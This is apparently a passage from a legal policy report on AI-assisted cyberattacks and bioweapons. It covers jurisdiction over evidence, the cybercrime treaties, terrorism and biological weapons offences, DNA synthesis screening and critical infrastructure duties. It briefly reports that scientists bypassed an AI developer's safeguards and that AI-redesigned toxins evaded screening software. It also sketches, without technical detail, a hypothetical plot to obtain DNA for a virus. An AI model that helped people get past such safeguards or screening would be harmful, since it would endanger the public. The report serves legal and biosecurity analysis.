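To prove any of these elements, the police first need a suspect. The hospital's records may lead only to the foreign servers where the agent ran. To connect the agent with the man, investigators need his account details, his payment records and, ideally, his instructions. The company that runs the agent may hold all three, but British police cannot simply search its premises abroad. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, an introduction to a treaty on electronic evidence, explains that evidence may be in "foreign, multiple, shifting or unknown jurisdictions" while police powers stop at the border, and that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision.

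Traditionally, one government asks another for mutual legal assistance, and the second obtains the evidence under its own law. This can take months. If the company is American, British authorities may have a quicker route, because an agreement in force since October 2022 lets them send orders directly to US providers when investigating crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Impairment and blackmail qualify, but simple unauthorised access does not, because its maximum is two years. The agreement covers companies that let the public process or store data by computer, which appears to include those that run AI models.

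Where such records exist, they may be better evidence than police usually find after a hack. An expert must interpret the technical traces of a conventional hack for the jury, whereas someone who uses an AI agent may leave a plain English instruction to attack a hospital. But if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer or a rented server, no AI company will have a copy of the instructions, and the police must recover them from that machine before the attacker wipes it.

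In the hospital example the man is in England, so no extradition is needed. If he were a Russian citizen in Russia, he would still be guilty under English law, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Extradition can fail between allies too. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to send Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking US government computers, to the United States, partly because of the likely effect on his health.

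Police capacity is the other limit, because it cannot grow as fast as the number of attacks. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the heads of two UK policing agencies said the prosecution over the Transport for London hack showed the need for a new kind of court order. The government had already promised such an order. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a summary from a society for technology lawyers, reports that the National Security Bill would create it, along with new search powers. In December the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) promised "robust controls" on people who pose a serious cyber threat and easier access to evidence during investigations.

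Such an order could restrict what a known hacker may do, perhaps before trial, but it cannot help police identify an unknown one. Easier access to evidence would probably help more in the hospital case, provided the new powers cover data held by foreign companies.

### What the two cybercrime conventions add

The Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty. It requires parties to criminalise certain conduct, including illegal access and interference with data and systems, to give police powers to secure electronic evidence, and to co-operate with one another (Council of Europe, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026 (CADE, *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime*, 2026). The UK, Australia, Canada and the United States are also parties,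 but India has long declined to join.

The convention has influenced laws well beyond its member countries. By December 2025, 134 countries had criminal offences largely in line with it, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. This helps with extradition and mutual assistance, which often require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, but a country with such laws may still respond slowly or not help at all.

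A second protocol to the convention would let investigators ask foreign service providers directly for subscriber information, the details that identify an account holder. The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to come into force. The Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026) records Hungary as the third country to ratify it, in February 2026, and CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* reports the fourth ratification, in April. Once in force between the countries concerned, the protocol could help police identify the holder of the account that controlled the agent, but would not necessarily help them obtain the instructions the man typed.

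The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could extend co-operation to countries outside the Budapest system. It would also require members to help one another collect electronic evidence of other crimes punishable by at least four years in prison, so it would cover the blackmail as well as the hacking. It is not yet in force, because it needs 40 ratifications. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and only three had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The UK, Australia and Canada had signed, but the United States had not.

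Even once in force, the convention could not make a government hand over a hacker it was protecting. Critics also fear that governments will use it to pursue dissidents. The idea for the convention came from Russia. A UN meeting is planned for January 2027 on whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol, and Propp sees the meeting as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

### Are cybercrime laws out of date?

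The countries that have proposed additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention disagree about whether AI needs its own offences. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares their proposals. China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information using AI. Russia wants to cover the criminal use of AI and add a catch-all offence for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems.

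Other governments want proof of a gap first. The UK proposes asking whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. Anjum and Abdalla similarly argue that the convention is technology-neutral and that using AI does not automatically turn an act into a new kind of crime.

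For the hospital attack, the cautious governments have the better argument. The British offences cover the man's conduct in detail, although Parliament wrote them before AI agents existed. As Anjum and Abdalla describe them, neither the Chinese nor the Russian proposal identifies a type of break-in that existing offences miss. Norway's test leaves room for AI-specific offences, since AI clearly changes the scale of attacks. But greater scale mostly means more offences of the same kind, which a court can consider at sentencing.

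Governments can also clarify an old offence whose meaning is uncertain, without creating a new one. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025) explains that the committee of countries overseeing the Budapest Convention issues guidance notes on how existing articles apply to particular problems, such as botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The committee also has a working group on AI, which may recommend further notes, according to the Council of Europe. The committee could, for example, state in a note that a person who directs an AI agent is responsible for the access it obtains. The note would not bind national courts, but it would help prosecutors in different countries interpret the law in the same way.

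A lone attacker who uses AI to plan a cyberattack can fall outside the law of conspiracy. Guidance on computer offences would not change that, so offences for planning may need more than guidance.

### Heavier sentences for using AI

Some governments have kept the existing offences but made the use of AI a reason for a heavier sentence. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 does this for crime in general. A court may increase a sentence if the offender's use of AI made the method insidious, hindered the victim's or the authorities' defences, or made the consequences worse. Colombia's law of the same year covers only identity fraud. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then US Deputy Attorney General, said that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. A bill introduced in Congress in November 2025 would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of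 fraud committed with AI.

The case for a heavier sentence is strongest where AI lets one person do as much damage as a gang. But English judges must already consider the offender's culpability and the harm he caused, intended or could have foreseen, so a man who used an AI agent to attack forty hospitals would receive a longer sentence than one who attacked a single hospital by hand, even without a special rule for AI. A rule covering every use of AI would also apply to a fraudster who asked a chatbot to correct his spelling. The Italian rule largely avoids this because it applies only where AI made the crime worse.

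The use of AI is also hard to prove, because investigators often find no trace of it after an attack. The rule might therefore mainly affect offenders who used a commercial service that keeps records. It is unlikely to deter many attackers either, because section 3ZA already allows a life sentence in the worst cases, and a longer maximum means little to someone who does not expect to be caught.

### Security researchers and the same offences

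In Britain, the main complaint that the law is out of date comes from people who defend computers, who argue that it covers too much. A hospital can hire someone to test its network because its consent makes the access authorised. But a researcher who finds a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use may commit the section 1 offence by checking, uninvited, whether their systems are vulnerable, and wanting to help is not a defence.

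AI makes this problem more pressing because attackers can now search for flaws automatically, and defenders want to do the same. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly in May 2026 that defenders need to run automated scans and AI-driven tests "at machine speed", which the 1990 Act's broad access offences were never designed to accommodate. Rapid7 sells security services and would benefit from a change in the law. In February 2026 an MP also proposed a review of whether the Act helps or hinders the security of critical infrastructure, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), a record of the debate.

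Prosecutors can decline to bring a case that is not in the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes how a senior police officer gave a researcher this reassurance after the researcher had entered a criminal's network. Researchers answer that a company cannot get insurance or instruct its staff based on such informal advice. In the United States, the Justice Department has had a written policy since 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research, although a later administration could withdraw it.

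The British government has promised a statutory defence, but the version that The Record's sources described in May 2026 was very narrow. It would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by one professional body would qualify. About 300 people held that accreditation, or roughly 0.4% of the workforce. The government fears that a broader defence would also give malicious hackers legal cover. Industry representatives reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States are less restrictive and have not reported difficulty prosecuting criminals as a result.

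In December the government repeated its promise, this time saying security companies would be able to test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution. Martin reported in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan did not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. The May proposals had required researchers to carry out tests personally, and did not specify whether work by an AI agent would count. If that condition survives, the defence might not cover a researcher who uses an agent to check hospitals for a dangerous flaw.

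## How does existing law try to stop an AI-assisted biological attack?

Making a biological weapon is a serious crime in nearly every country, whether or not AI helped. Police can arrest a plotter long before anyone falls ill, if they learn of the plot in time. The law on materials is weaker. Governments have long restricted who may hold certain dangerous organisms, but at the end of 2026 most still let companies make DNA to order without checking what it was for.

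Suppose a woman in England with a biology degree, working alone, wants to start an outbreak. She asks an AI model how to do it, orders custom DNA from a company abroad, tries to produce a virus from it in a rented laboratory, and plans to release the virus in a city. Someone with her training may gain more from AI than a beginner would.

### Where the offences come from

Most national offences derive from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a treaty that nearly every country has joined. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a deadly virus to develop a vaccine, but not to use as a weapon. The treaty doesn't list specific organisms, so it would also cover a new one designed by an AI model.

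The convention binds governments and requires each to prohibit the same conduct on its territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to ban private groups and individuals from making, acquiring or using biological weapons, and to control related materials. British and Australian criminal law closely follows the convention's wording, and the US offence applies a similar test. Controls on materials vary much more from country to country.

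### Planning the attack

Under English law, the woman can commit an offence while she is still asking questions. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 also to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors need not prove that she planned an attack. The courts have limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes a train timetable and probably most textbooks. A reasonable excuse, such as academic research or journalism, is a defence.

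This offence is awkward to apply to AI answers. A terrorist manual is a single document that a jury can read, whereas a model might give the woman forty ordinary answers that are dangerous only in combination. If she saves the conversation, prosecutors can present it as one record. If she only reads the answers on her screen, they would have to argue that text the model has just composed is a "document or record" that she viewed, an argument that appears to be untested.

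The more powerful offence is section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which carries a life sentence. It covers any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism, even slight preparation, if the person intends to commit such an act or help someone else to. Planning with a chatbot is not a conspiracy, so a lone cyberattacker may escape liability, but section 5 requires no accomplice. A single question to a model could be enough if prosecutors proved what the user meant to do with the answer, and the user's other messages might prove it.

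Section 5 applies only to terrorism. The attacker must aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, and must act for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If the woman wants revenge on a former employer, or simply wants to kill people, section 5 does not cover her planning.

This mattered in the case of Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. He had made ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and had a copy of an al-Qaeda training manual, but the authorities could not establish that he had killed for a cause. Prosecutors were still able to charge him with making the ricin and possessing the manual, because neither offence requires a terrorist motive. In 2025 Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, recommended a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people for any reason. Ministers said they would change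 the law. Such an offence would cover the woman's planning whatever her motive.

Australia's Criminal Code also punishes any act in preparation for a terrorist act with up to life in prison, and it too requires a political, religious or ideological cause. Its offence of collecting documents is narrower than section 58 because the document must be connected with preparation for a terrorist act, and the accused must know this or be reckless about it. US federal law has no general offence of preparing for terrorism alone. Prosecutors rely mainly on conspiracy, attempt (which requires a substantial step towards the crime) and the ban on giving material support to terrorists.

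The countries differ most over sharing information. In Britain it is an offence to provide instruction in making biological weapons, even to the public at large, unless the person can show that the purpose had nothing to do with terrorism. In the United States, where the constitution strongly protects speech, the equivalent federal offence requires more. The person must intend that someone use the information for a violent federal crime, or must know that a particular recipient plans to. Someone who posted a model's instructions on a public forum out of bravado would therefore be at much greater risk of conviction in Britain. (Whether the model's developer could be liable for the same answers is a separate question.)

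Police can use these offences only if they learn of the plot. An AI company may see the first sign of one, but its records can be hard to interpret. The scientists Anthropic blocked in September 2026 had bypassed its safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain regions. Yet according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic described them as "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. On those facts alone, a British prosecutor would be unlikely to prove preparation for terrorism, and a researcher might well have a reasonable excuse for having the information.

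### Making, keeping and releasing the agent

Once the woman starts work in the laboratory, her motive matters less. The UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it an offence, punishable by life imprisonment, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. Prosecutors do not have to prove that she had chosen a victim or a date. If her experiment fails, she may still be guilty of an attempt.

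A plotter can also be guilty of an attempt if the police have deceived him. In 2015 an English court jailed Mohammed Ali for eight years for trying to buy ricin online, even though the seller was an undercover FBI agent and Ali had never been close to obtaining any. Prosecutors charged him under the equivalent law on chemical weapons, which also covers ricin.

Ordering the DNA is less clearly an offence under the 1974 Act. The Act covers "any microbial or other biological agent", and a fragment of DNA that cannot infect anyone may not be one. The US definition explicitly includes a synthesised component of a microorganism if the component can cause disease. In England, prosecutors would probably treat the order as an attempt to produce the virus or, if she had a terrorist purpose, as preparation for terrorism.

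The 1974 Act also applies to suppliers. Nobody may transfer a biological agent or toxin if they know, or have reason to believe, that someone is likely to use it for a non-peaceful purpose. A company will seldom have such a reason unless it examines its orders, so this offence gives a careless supplier little incentive to start checking.

Australia's Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 applies the same test of peaceful purpose. Section 175 of title 18 of the US Code creates two offences. Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon carries up to life in prison. Possessing a type or quantity of agent that research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify carries up to ten years, even if prosecutors cannot prove that the owner meant to use it as a weapon. The lesser offence makes early arrest easier, because the circumstances may be suspicious long before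 the intention is clear.

If the woman releases the virus, she commits murder if anyone dies, or attempted murder if nobody dies but she meant to kill. Prosecuting her for either offence cannot contain an outbreak. Even the offences that apply before a release are often charged too late, because police tend to find the evidence only when they search someone's home for another reason. In Rudakubana's case, they found the ricin after the murders.

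### Licences for listed pathogens

A would-be attacker used to have to get the organism from a laboratory or collection, or find it in nature. Governments therefore regulate the places that hold the most dangerous organisms. In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires anyone who keeps or uses a listed pathogen or toxin to notify the government first. Police can then inspect the premises and demand better security, and ministers can bar a named person from access. Australia requires laboratories to register their holdings of "security sensitive biological agents" and check the backgrounds of staff who handle the most dangerous ones.

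The US equivalent is the Federal Select Agent Program, under which laboratories must register and the FBI checks individual staff. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond this programme, which covers only certain agents and toxins. For everything else, the country relies on narrower laws, official guidance and self-regulation.

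These schemes work best against an insider, or an outsider who tries to steal from a registered laboratory. The woman avoids them by ordering DNA. She may well break the notification rules, because the British list includes genetic material linked to a listed organism's ability to cause disease, and the US programme covers nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce a listed virus. But the duty to notify falls on her, and she will not comply. The company that sells her the DNA has no duty to ask whether she has done so.

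Lists also work poorly for newly designed sequences, because they identify an organism by its name or its resemblance to a known one, while the danger comes from what the organism can do. The US smallpox statute, for example, covers any derivative of the virus that contains more than 85% of its gene sequence. The rule is clear, but a sufficiently altered virus would fall outside it. Someone using an AI protein-design tool can change much of a sequence while trying to preserve its function.

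Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act handles new designs better, at least in principle. It requires a licence to work with organisms in the higher risk groups, and an organism can belong to one of those groups without appearing on any list. The Act's definition of a human pathogen also includes nucleic acids and proteins. However, someone still has to recognise that an untested sequence is dangerous.

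### How synthesis screening works

Synthesis screening checks DNA orders at the point of sale. A laboratory usually orders DNA online by sending a company the sequence it needs, written in letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, or nucleotides. Before making the DNA, a company that screens uses software to compare the order, piece by piece, with sequences of concern, meaning those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The 2024 US framework set each piece at 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

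Many matches pose no threat, because dangerous organisms share a lot of DNA with harmless relatives. The 2024 framework let companies exempt sequences that posed no known risk. If a match still looks worrying, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, for instance whether they work at a laboratory that studies the organism. It then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that US health department guidance recommends a similar check whenever someone passes such DNA on to another person, with a record of each transfer.

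A benchtop synthesiser complicates screening because it makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The machine has to check each job itself or send it to someone who will.

If the woman sent a known virus's sequence to a company that screened properly, the software would probably flag it, and she would struggle to name an employer or project that explained the order. The company would refuse the order and might report her. If it did, police would have a lead before she had anything dangerous, which the criminal offences alone cannot give them.

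Companies began screening DNA orders out of both public embarrassment and principle. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private firms introduced the first safeguards in response to scientists making poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA in 2002. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites this purchase as one demonstration that existing safeguards could fail. The leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily.

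Screening remains patchy. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify, though some of the others may screen without saying so. The consortium's large members handle far more orders than most suppliers, so the share of DNA that goes unscreened is probably much smaller than the share of suppliers without identifiable screening, but a determined buyer needs only one supplier that does not screen.

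### Where screening is compulsory

To widen screening of synthetic nucleic acids, Britain relies on voluntary guidance and the United States on conditions attached to public funding, while the European Commission has proposed a compulsory rule for the whole market. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three approaches.

The US policy, dated 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for mandatory screening. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight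 years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the technical rules and test whether the screening software works. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. But the policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also does not take full effect until October 2027. If the woman had been working in a privately funded American laboratory in December 2026, her supplier would have had no federal duty to screen her order.

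In October 2024 the UK government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The guidance recommends screening both customers and sequences, but has no penalties. It states that it "supports and builds upon existing domestic legislation". In a policy paper, the government described the added risk from wider access to synthetic DNA as possibly "a small increase", which helps to explain why the measure is so light.

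Ministers later seemed more worried. In August 2026 they were considering new legislation on biological weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources. One option reported was to amend existing law to require screening. The government spokesperson quoted in the report did not promise a bill.

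The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, partly because national rules were "divergent or absent". According to Mehta and Hopkins, who expect adoption in 2027, every business that sells or makes synthetic nucleic acids in the EU would have to comply, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions* reported, and the Austrian Parliament's list of EU documents includes a Council working paper on it from September. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, recommends going further by licensing the end users of the most worrying products, as governments already do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

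New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, not over screening.

| Jurisdiction | Position at the end of 2026 | Who has to comply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers considering a law | Nobody | The Star; UK government |
| US (federal) | Funding condition, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their custom | NTI |
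| EU | Compulsory rule proposed | Nobody yet | Mehta and Hopkins |
| New Zealand | Compulsory rule in a stalled bill | Nobody yet | Mehta and Hopkins |
| Australia | No screening condition on import permits in May 2026 | Nobody | DISR |

China and India have no national policy on screening, according to Mehta and Hopkins, though large Chinese companies such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

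### Could Australia require screening without a new law?

On 4 May 2026 more than 125 people sent Julie Collins, Australia's agriculture minister, a letter arguing that her department could act immediately. DISR, the industry department, later released the letter under freedom of information law. The signatories included biosecurity specialists, the philosopher Toby Ord, the independent MP Kate Chaney and an employee of Anthropic, along with students, retired people and other members of the public.

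The letter's signatories argue that expertise used to be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and that AI has removed it. They cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. They conclude that governments should control the DNA itself. Because many Australians order it from abroad, they call imported DNA a "physical chokepoint".

The signatories base their legal argument on the Biosecurity Act 2015, which the government uses to keep out foreign pests and diseases. The Director of Biosecurity can attach conditions to import permits, which the department administers through the BICON system. According to their letter, the permits for synthetic nucleic acids do not require importers to use a supplier that screens. They say the Director could add this condition immediately. They also point out that Australia's policy is to reduce biosecurity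 risk to a very low level, and that the National AI Plan makes regulators responsible for AI-related harms in their own fields.

The letter makes three recommendations. Permits should require the importer to buy from a supplier that screens orders and, if it finds a sequence of concern, verifies the customer's identity and legitimacy. The department should prioritise higher-risk permits when it applies its "fit and proper person" test, a government background check on applicants. It should also review the whole system, including DNA made in Australia, benchtop machines and ways to verify that suppliers comply.

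The letter describes a greater danger than the evidence supports. AI has made expertise less of a barrier, but in the largest laboratory trial most beginners still failed with AI's help. The proposal doesn't depend on the stronger claim, though, because a cheap check on who is buying the DNA of a dangerous virus would make sense even if AI had increased the risk only modestly.

The legal argument is plausible but not certain to succeed. The Act defines biosecurity risk by the likelihood that a disease or pest will enter Australia, establish itself or spread there, and by the harm it could do. Officials usually worry about goods that carry an infection, but dried DNA carries none and would lead to disease only if someone deliberately turned it into a pathogen. An importer objecting to the new condition could argue that the power is not meant for preventing such a crime. The department could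 reply that the definition covers any likely spread of disease and does not exclude deliberate causes. That reply is stronger for the sequences of dangerous viruses than for the great majority of orders, which could never cause a disease. But the proposed condition would require little of ordinary importers beyond choosing a supplier that screens, which makes it easier to defend as proportionate.

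It is unclear whether Collins replied, or whether the department has changed its permits since.

Even if the power is wide enough, it applies only at the border. It would not cover DNA that an Australian company makes for an Australian customer. It also would not cover DNA made on a benchtop machine, unless the government separately restricted the machines. The signatories leave both problems to the proposed review. The condition also would not stop someone who ignores the permit system and has a small, unlabelled tube sent by post, although it would give prosecutors another offence to charge.

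Verification is the other weak point, because Australian officials cannot easily inspect foreign suppliers. The letter asks only for "appropriate mechanisms". The US policy, issued six months later, may offer one. If NIST's tests prove reliable, an Australian permit could require the use of a supplier that the United States has certified.

### The campaign for a law covering the whole US market

In June 2026, a month after the Australian letter, a much more prominent group made a similar demand in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation organised the letter with another think tank,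 the Institute for Progress.

The signatories asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic nucleic acids and for the equipment that makes them. They were more cautious in their claims about AI than the Australians. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026) calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. It also asks suppliers to record every order, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source even when no single sequence looked suspicious.

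AI companies had a reason to support this law, since it would put the cost of preventing misuse on another industry. The federal policy of November also places responsibility on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. But some DNA makers want the law too. Jason Gammack, who runs the manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, supports it in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Anthropic also proposed in June 2026, the month of the letter, that frontier developers should have to test their own models for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency.

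The main proposal before Congress is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the Senate in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before that term begins in January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

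NTI wants the merged law to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write binding rules. A statute would last longer than the November policy, which a future president could revise or withdraw.

States have also begun to act. California has had a statute on gene synthesis purchases by its public universities since 2022, and legislators there and in New York have introduced broader bills. The June letter encouraged states to consider their own requirements, provided they followed existing federal and industry guidelines.

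### Cost, evasion and freedom to research

Companies that already screen are more likely to gain than lose from a compulsory rule, because their competitors would have to pay for screening too. The burden would fall on small suppliers, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest firms. Franz, Hovde and Weathers reply in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that free screening software has greatly reduced the cost. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

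That figure deserves some caution because the think tank that produced the analysis, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, supports screening, and its director of biosecurity policy signed the Australian letter. Any such estimate also depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a catastrophic attack, which nobody can measure. But the cost of screening is easier to check, and it is low enough that the case for screening does not depend on the exact ratio. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records a British minister's answer that the science department had invited the think tank to present its findings.

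Public bodies will also need money and staff time to carry out the November policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), which summarises reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomes the policy but doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

Evasion is a harder problem. Esvelt points out that an attacker could order short pieces from several suppliers, each of which would see only a harmless-looking part. The 2024 US framework was due to require some means of detecting pieces that a buyer could assemble, but the government replaced it before that requirement took effect. Keeping records of every order, as the June letter proposes, would help investigators connect such purchases afterwards. To stop them in advance, suppliers would have to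 share information about their customers, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and is especially difficult between American and Chinese companies.

AI may also help an attacker to disguise a sequence. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. Updated software caught most of them, but still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that screening based on lists will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time, and recommends building AI into the screening software. A statute that requires suppliers to pass regularly updated tests, as the November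 policy does, is more likely to keep up than one that names particular sequences, which would quickly go out of date.

Other routes avoid the check altogether. The US policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, cited by 王方. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require them to. Scientists can also modify DNA in many ways without ordering it. A national law cannot bind a foreign supplier with no customers in that country, although the size of the American market gives US rules some influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's DNA orders.

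Supporters of screening mostly accept these limits. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, who signed the June letter, calls screening one part of a "layered defense" that should also include control over who can use the most capable biological tools. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Even imperfect screening would make the woman in England place more orders with more suppliers, giving someone more chances to notice her, but it would hardly affect a state weapons programme with its own equipment.

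Scientists have worried more about other new rules than about screening. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk pathogen research, which applies to plans to create dangerous organisms designed on a computer. It does not apply to purely computational work unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gronvall thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, said it could be too permissive or too restrictive depending on how officials applied it.

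Screening interferes with research much less, because it does not tell scientists what they may study. Most orders match nothing dangerous, and a virologist at a known laboratory can usually explain one that does. Screening could still delay researchers at small or new institutions, whose legitimacy is harder to confirm. The US penalties may also make universities overcautious, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A law that placed the main duty on sellers, as NTI proposes, would give universities less reason to restrict their own staff.

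## What must operators of critical infrastructure do, and does it cover AI threats?

Operators of essential services have the most direct legal duty to prevent an AI-assisted attack. In Australia, the UK and some American industries, they must assess the risks to their systems, take reasonable precautions and report serious incidents. These duties cover attacks that use AI because they are based on the danger to the service, whatever tools the attacker uses. But they rarely bind the company that made the AI, and they often exempt small operators, which tend to have the weakest defences.

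Laws on critical infrastructure usually share a basic design. The government designates the most important services, and their operators must manage risks and report incidents. A regulator can inspect and penalise operators, and ministers can give them orders in an emergency.

### Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act) is one of the broadest laws of this kind. It first covered electricity, gas, water and ports. In 2021 Parliament extended it to 11 sectors, including healthcare, food, communications and data storage. The Act covers an asset if it meets the definition for its type or if the minister declares it critical. For example, a water system qualifies if it has at least 100,000 connections, and a hospital if it has a general intensive care unit.

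A water company with 150,000 connections must tell the government who owns and controls its network. It must also have a written risk management programme that deals with cyberattacks, untrustworthy staff, suppliers, physical intrusion and natural hazards. The company must minimise or eliminate any material risk a hazard poses, as far as is reasonably practicable. Its board must approve an annual report to the regulator.

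The programme must take account of AI if AI makes an attack more likely. Attackers now use automated tools to search for forgotten passwords, so a company that leaves a remote connection to its pumps unprotected will find it harder to argue that this is reasonable. But the rules let a company meet its cyber duties by following one of several established standards. One option is the lowest level of the Essential Eight, a list of basic defences from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency. The 2023 edition gave organisations 48 hours to fix critical flaws in internet-facing services. Attackers have exploited a flaw within 24 hours of a working demonstration, so a company could follow the standard and still be attacked before it fixes the flaw.

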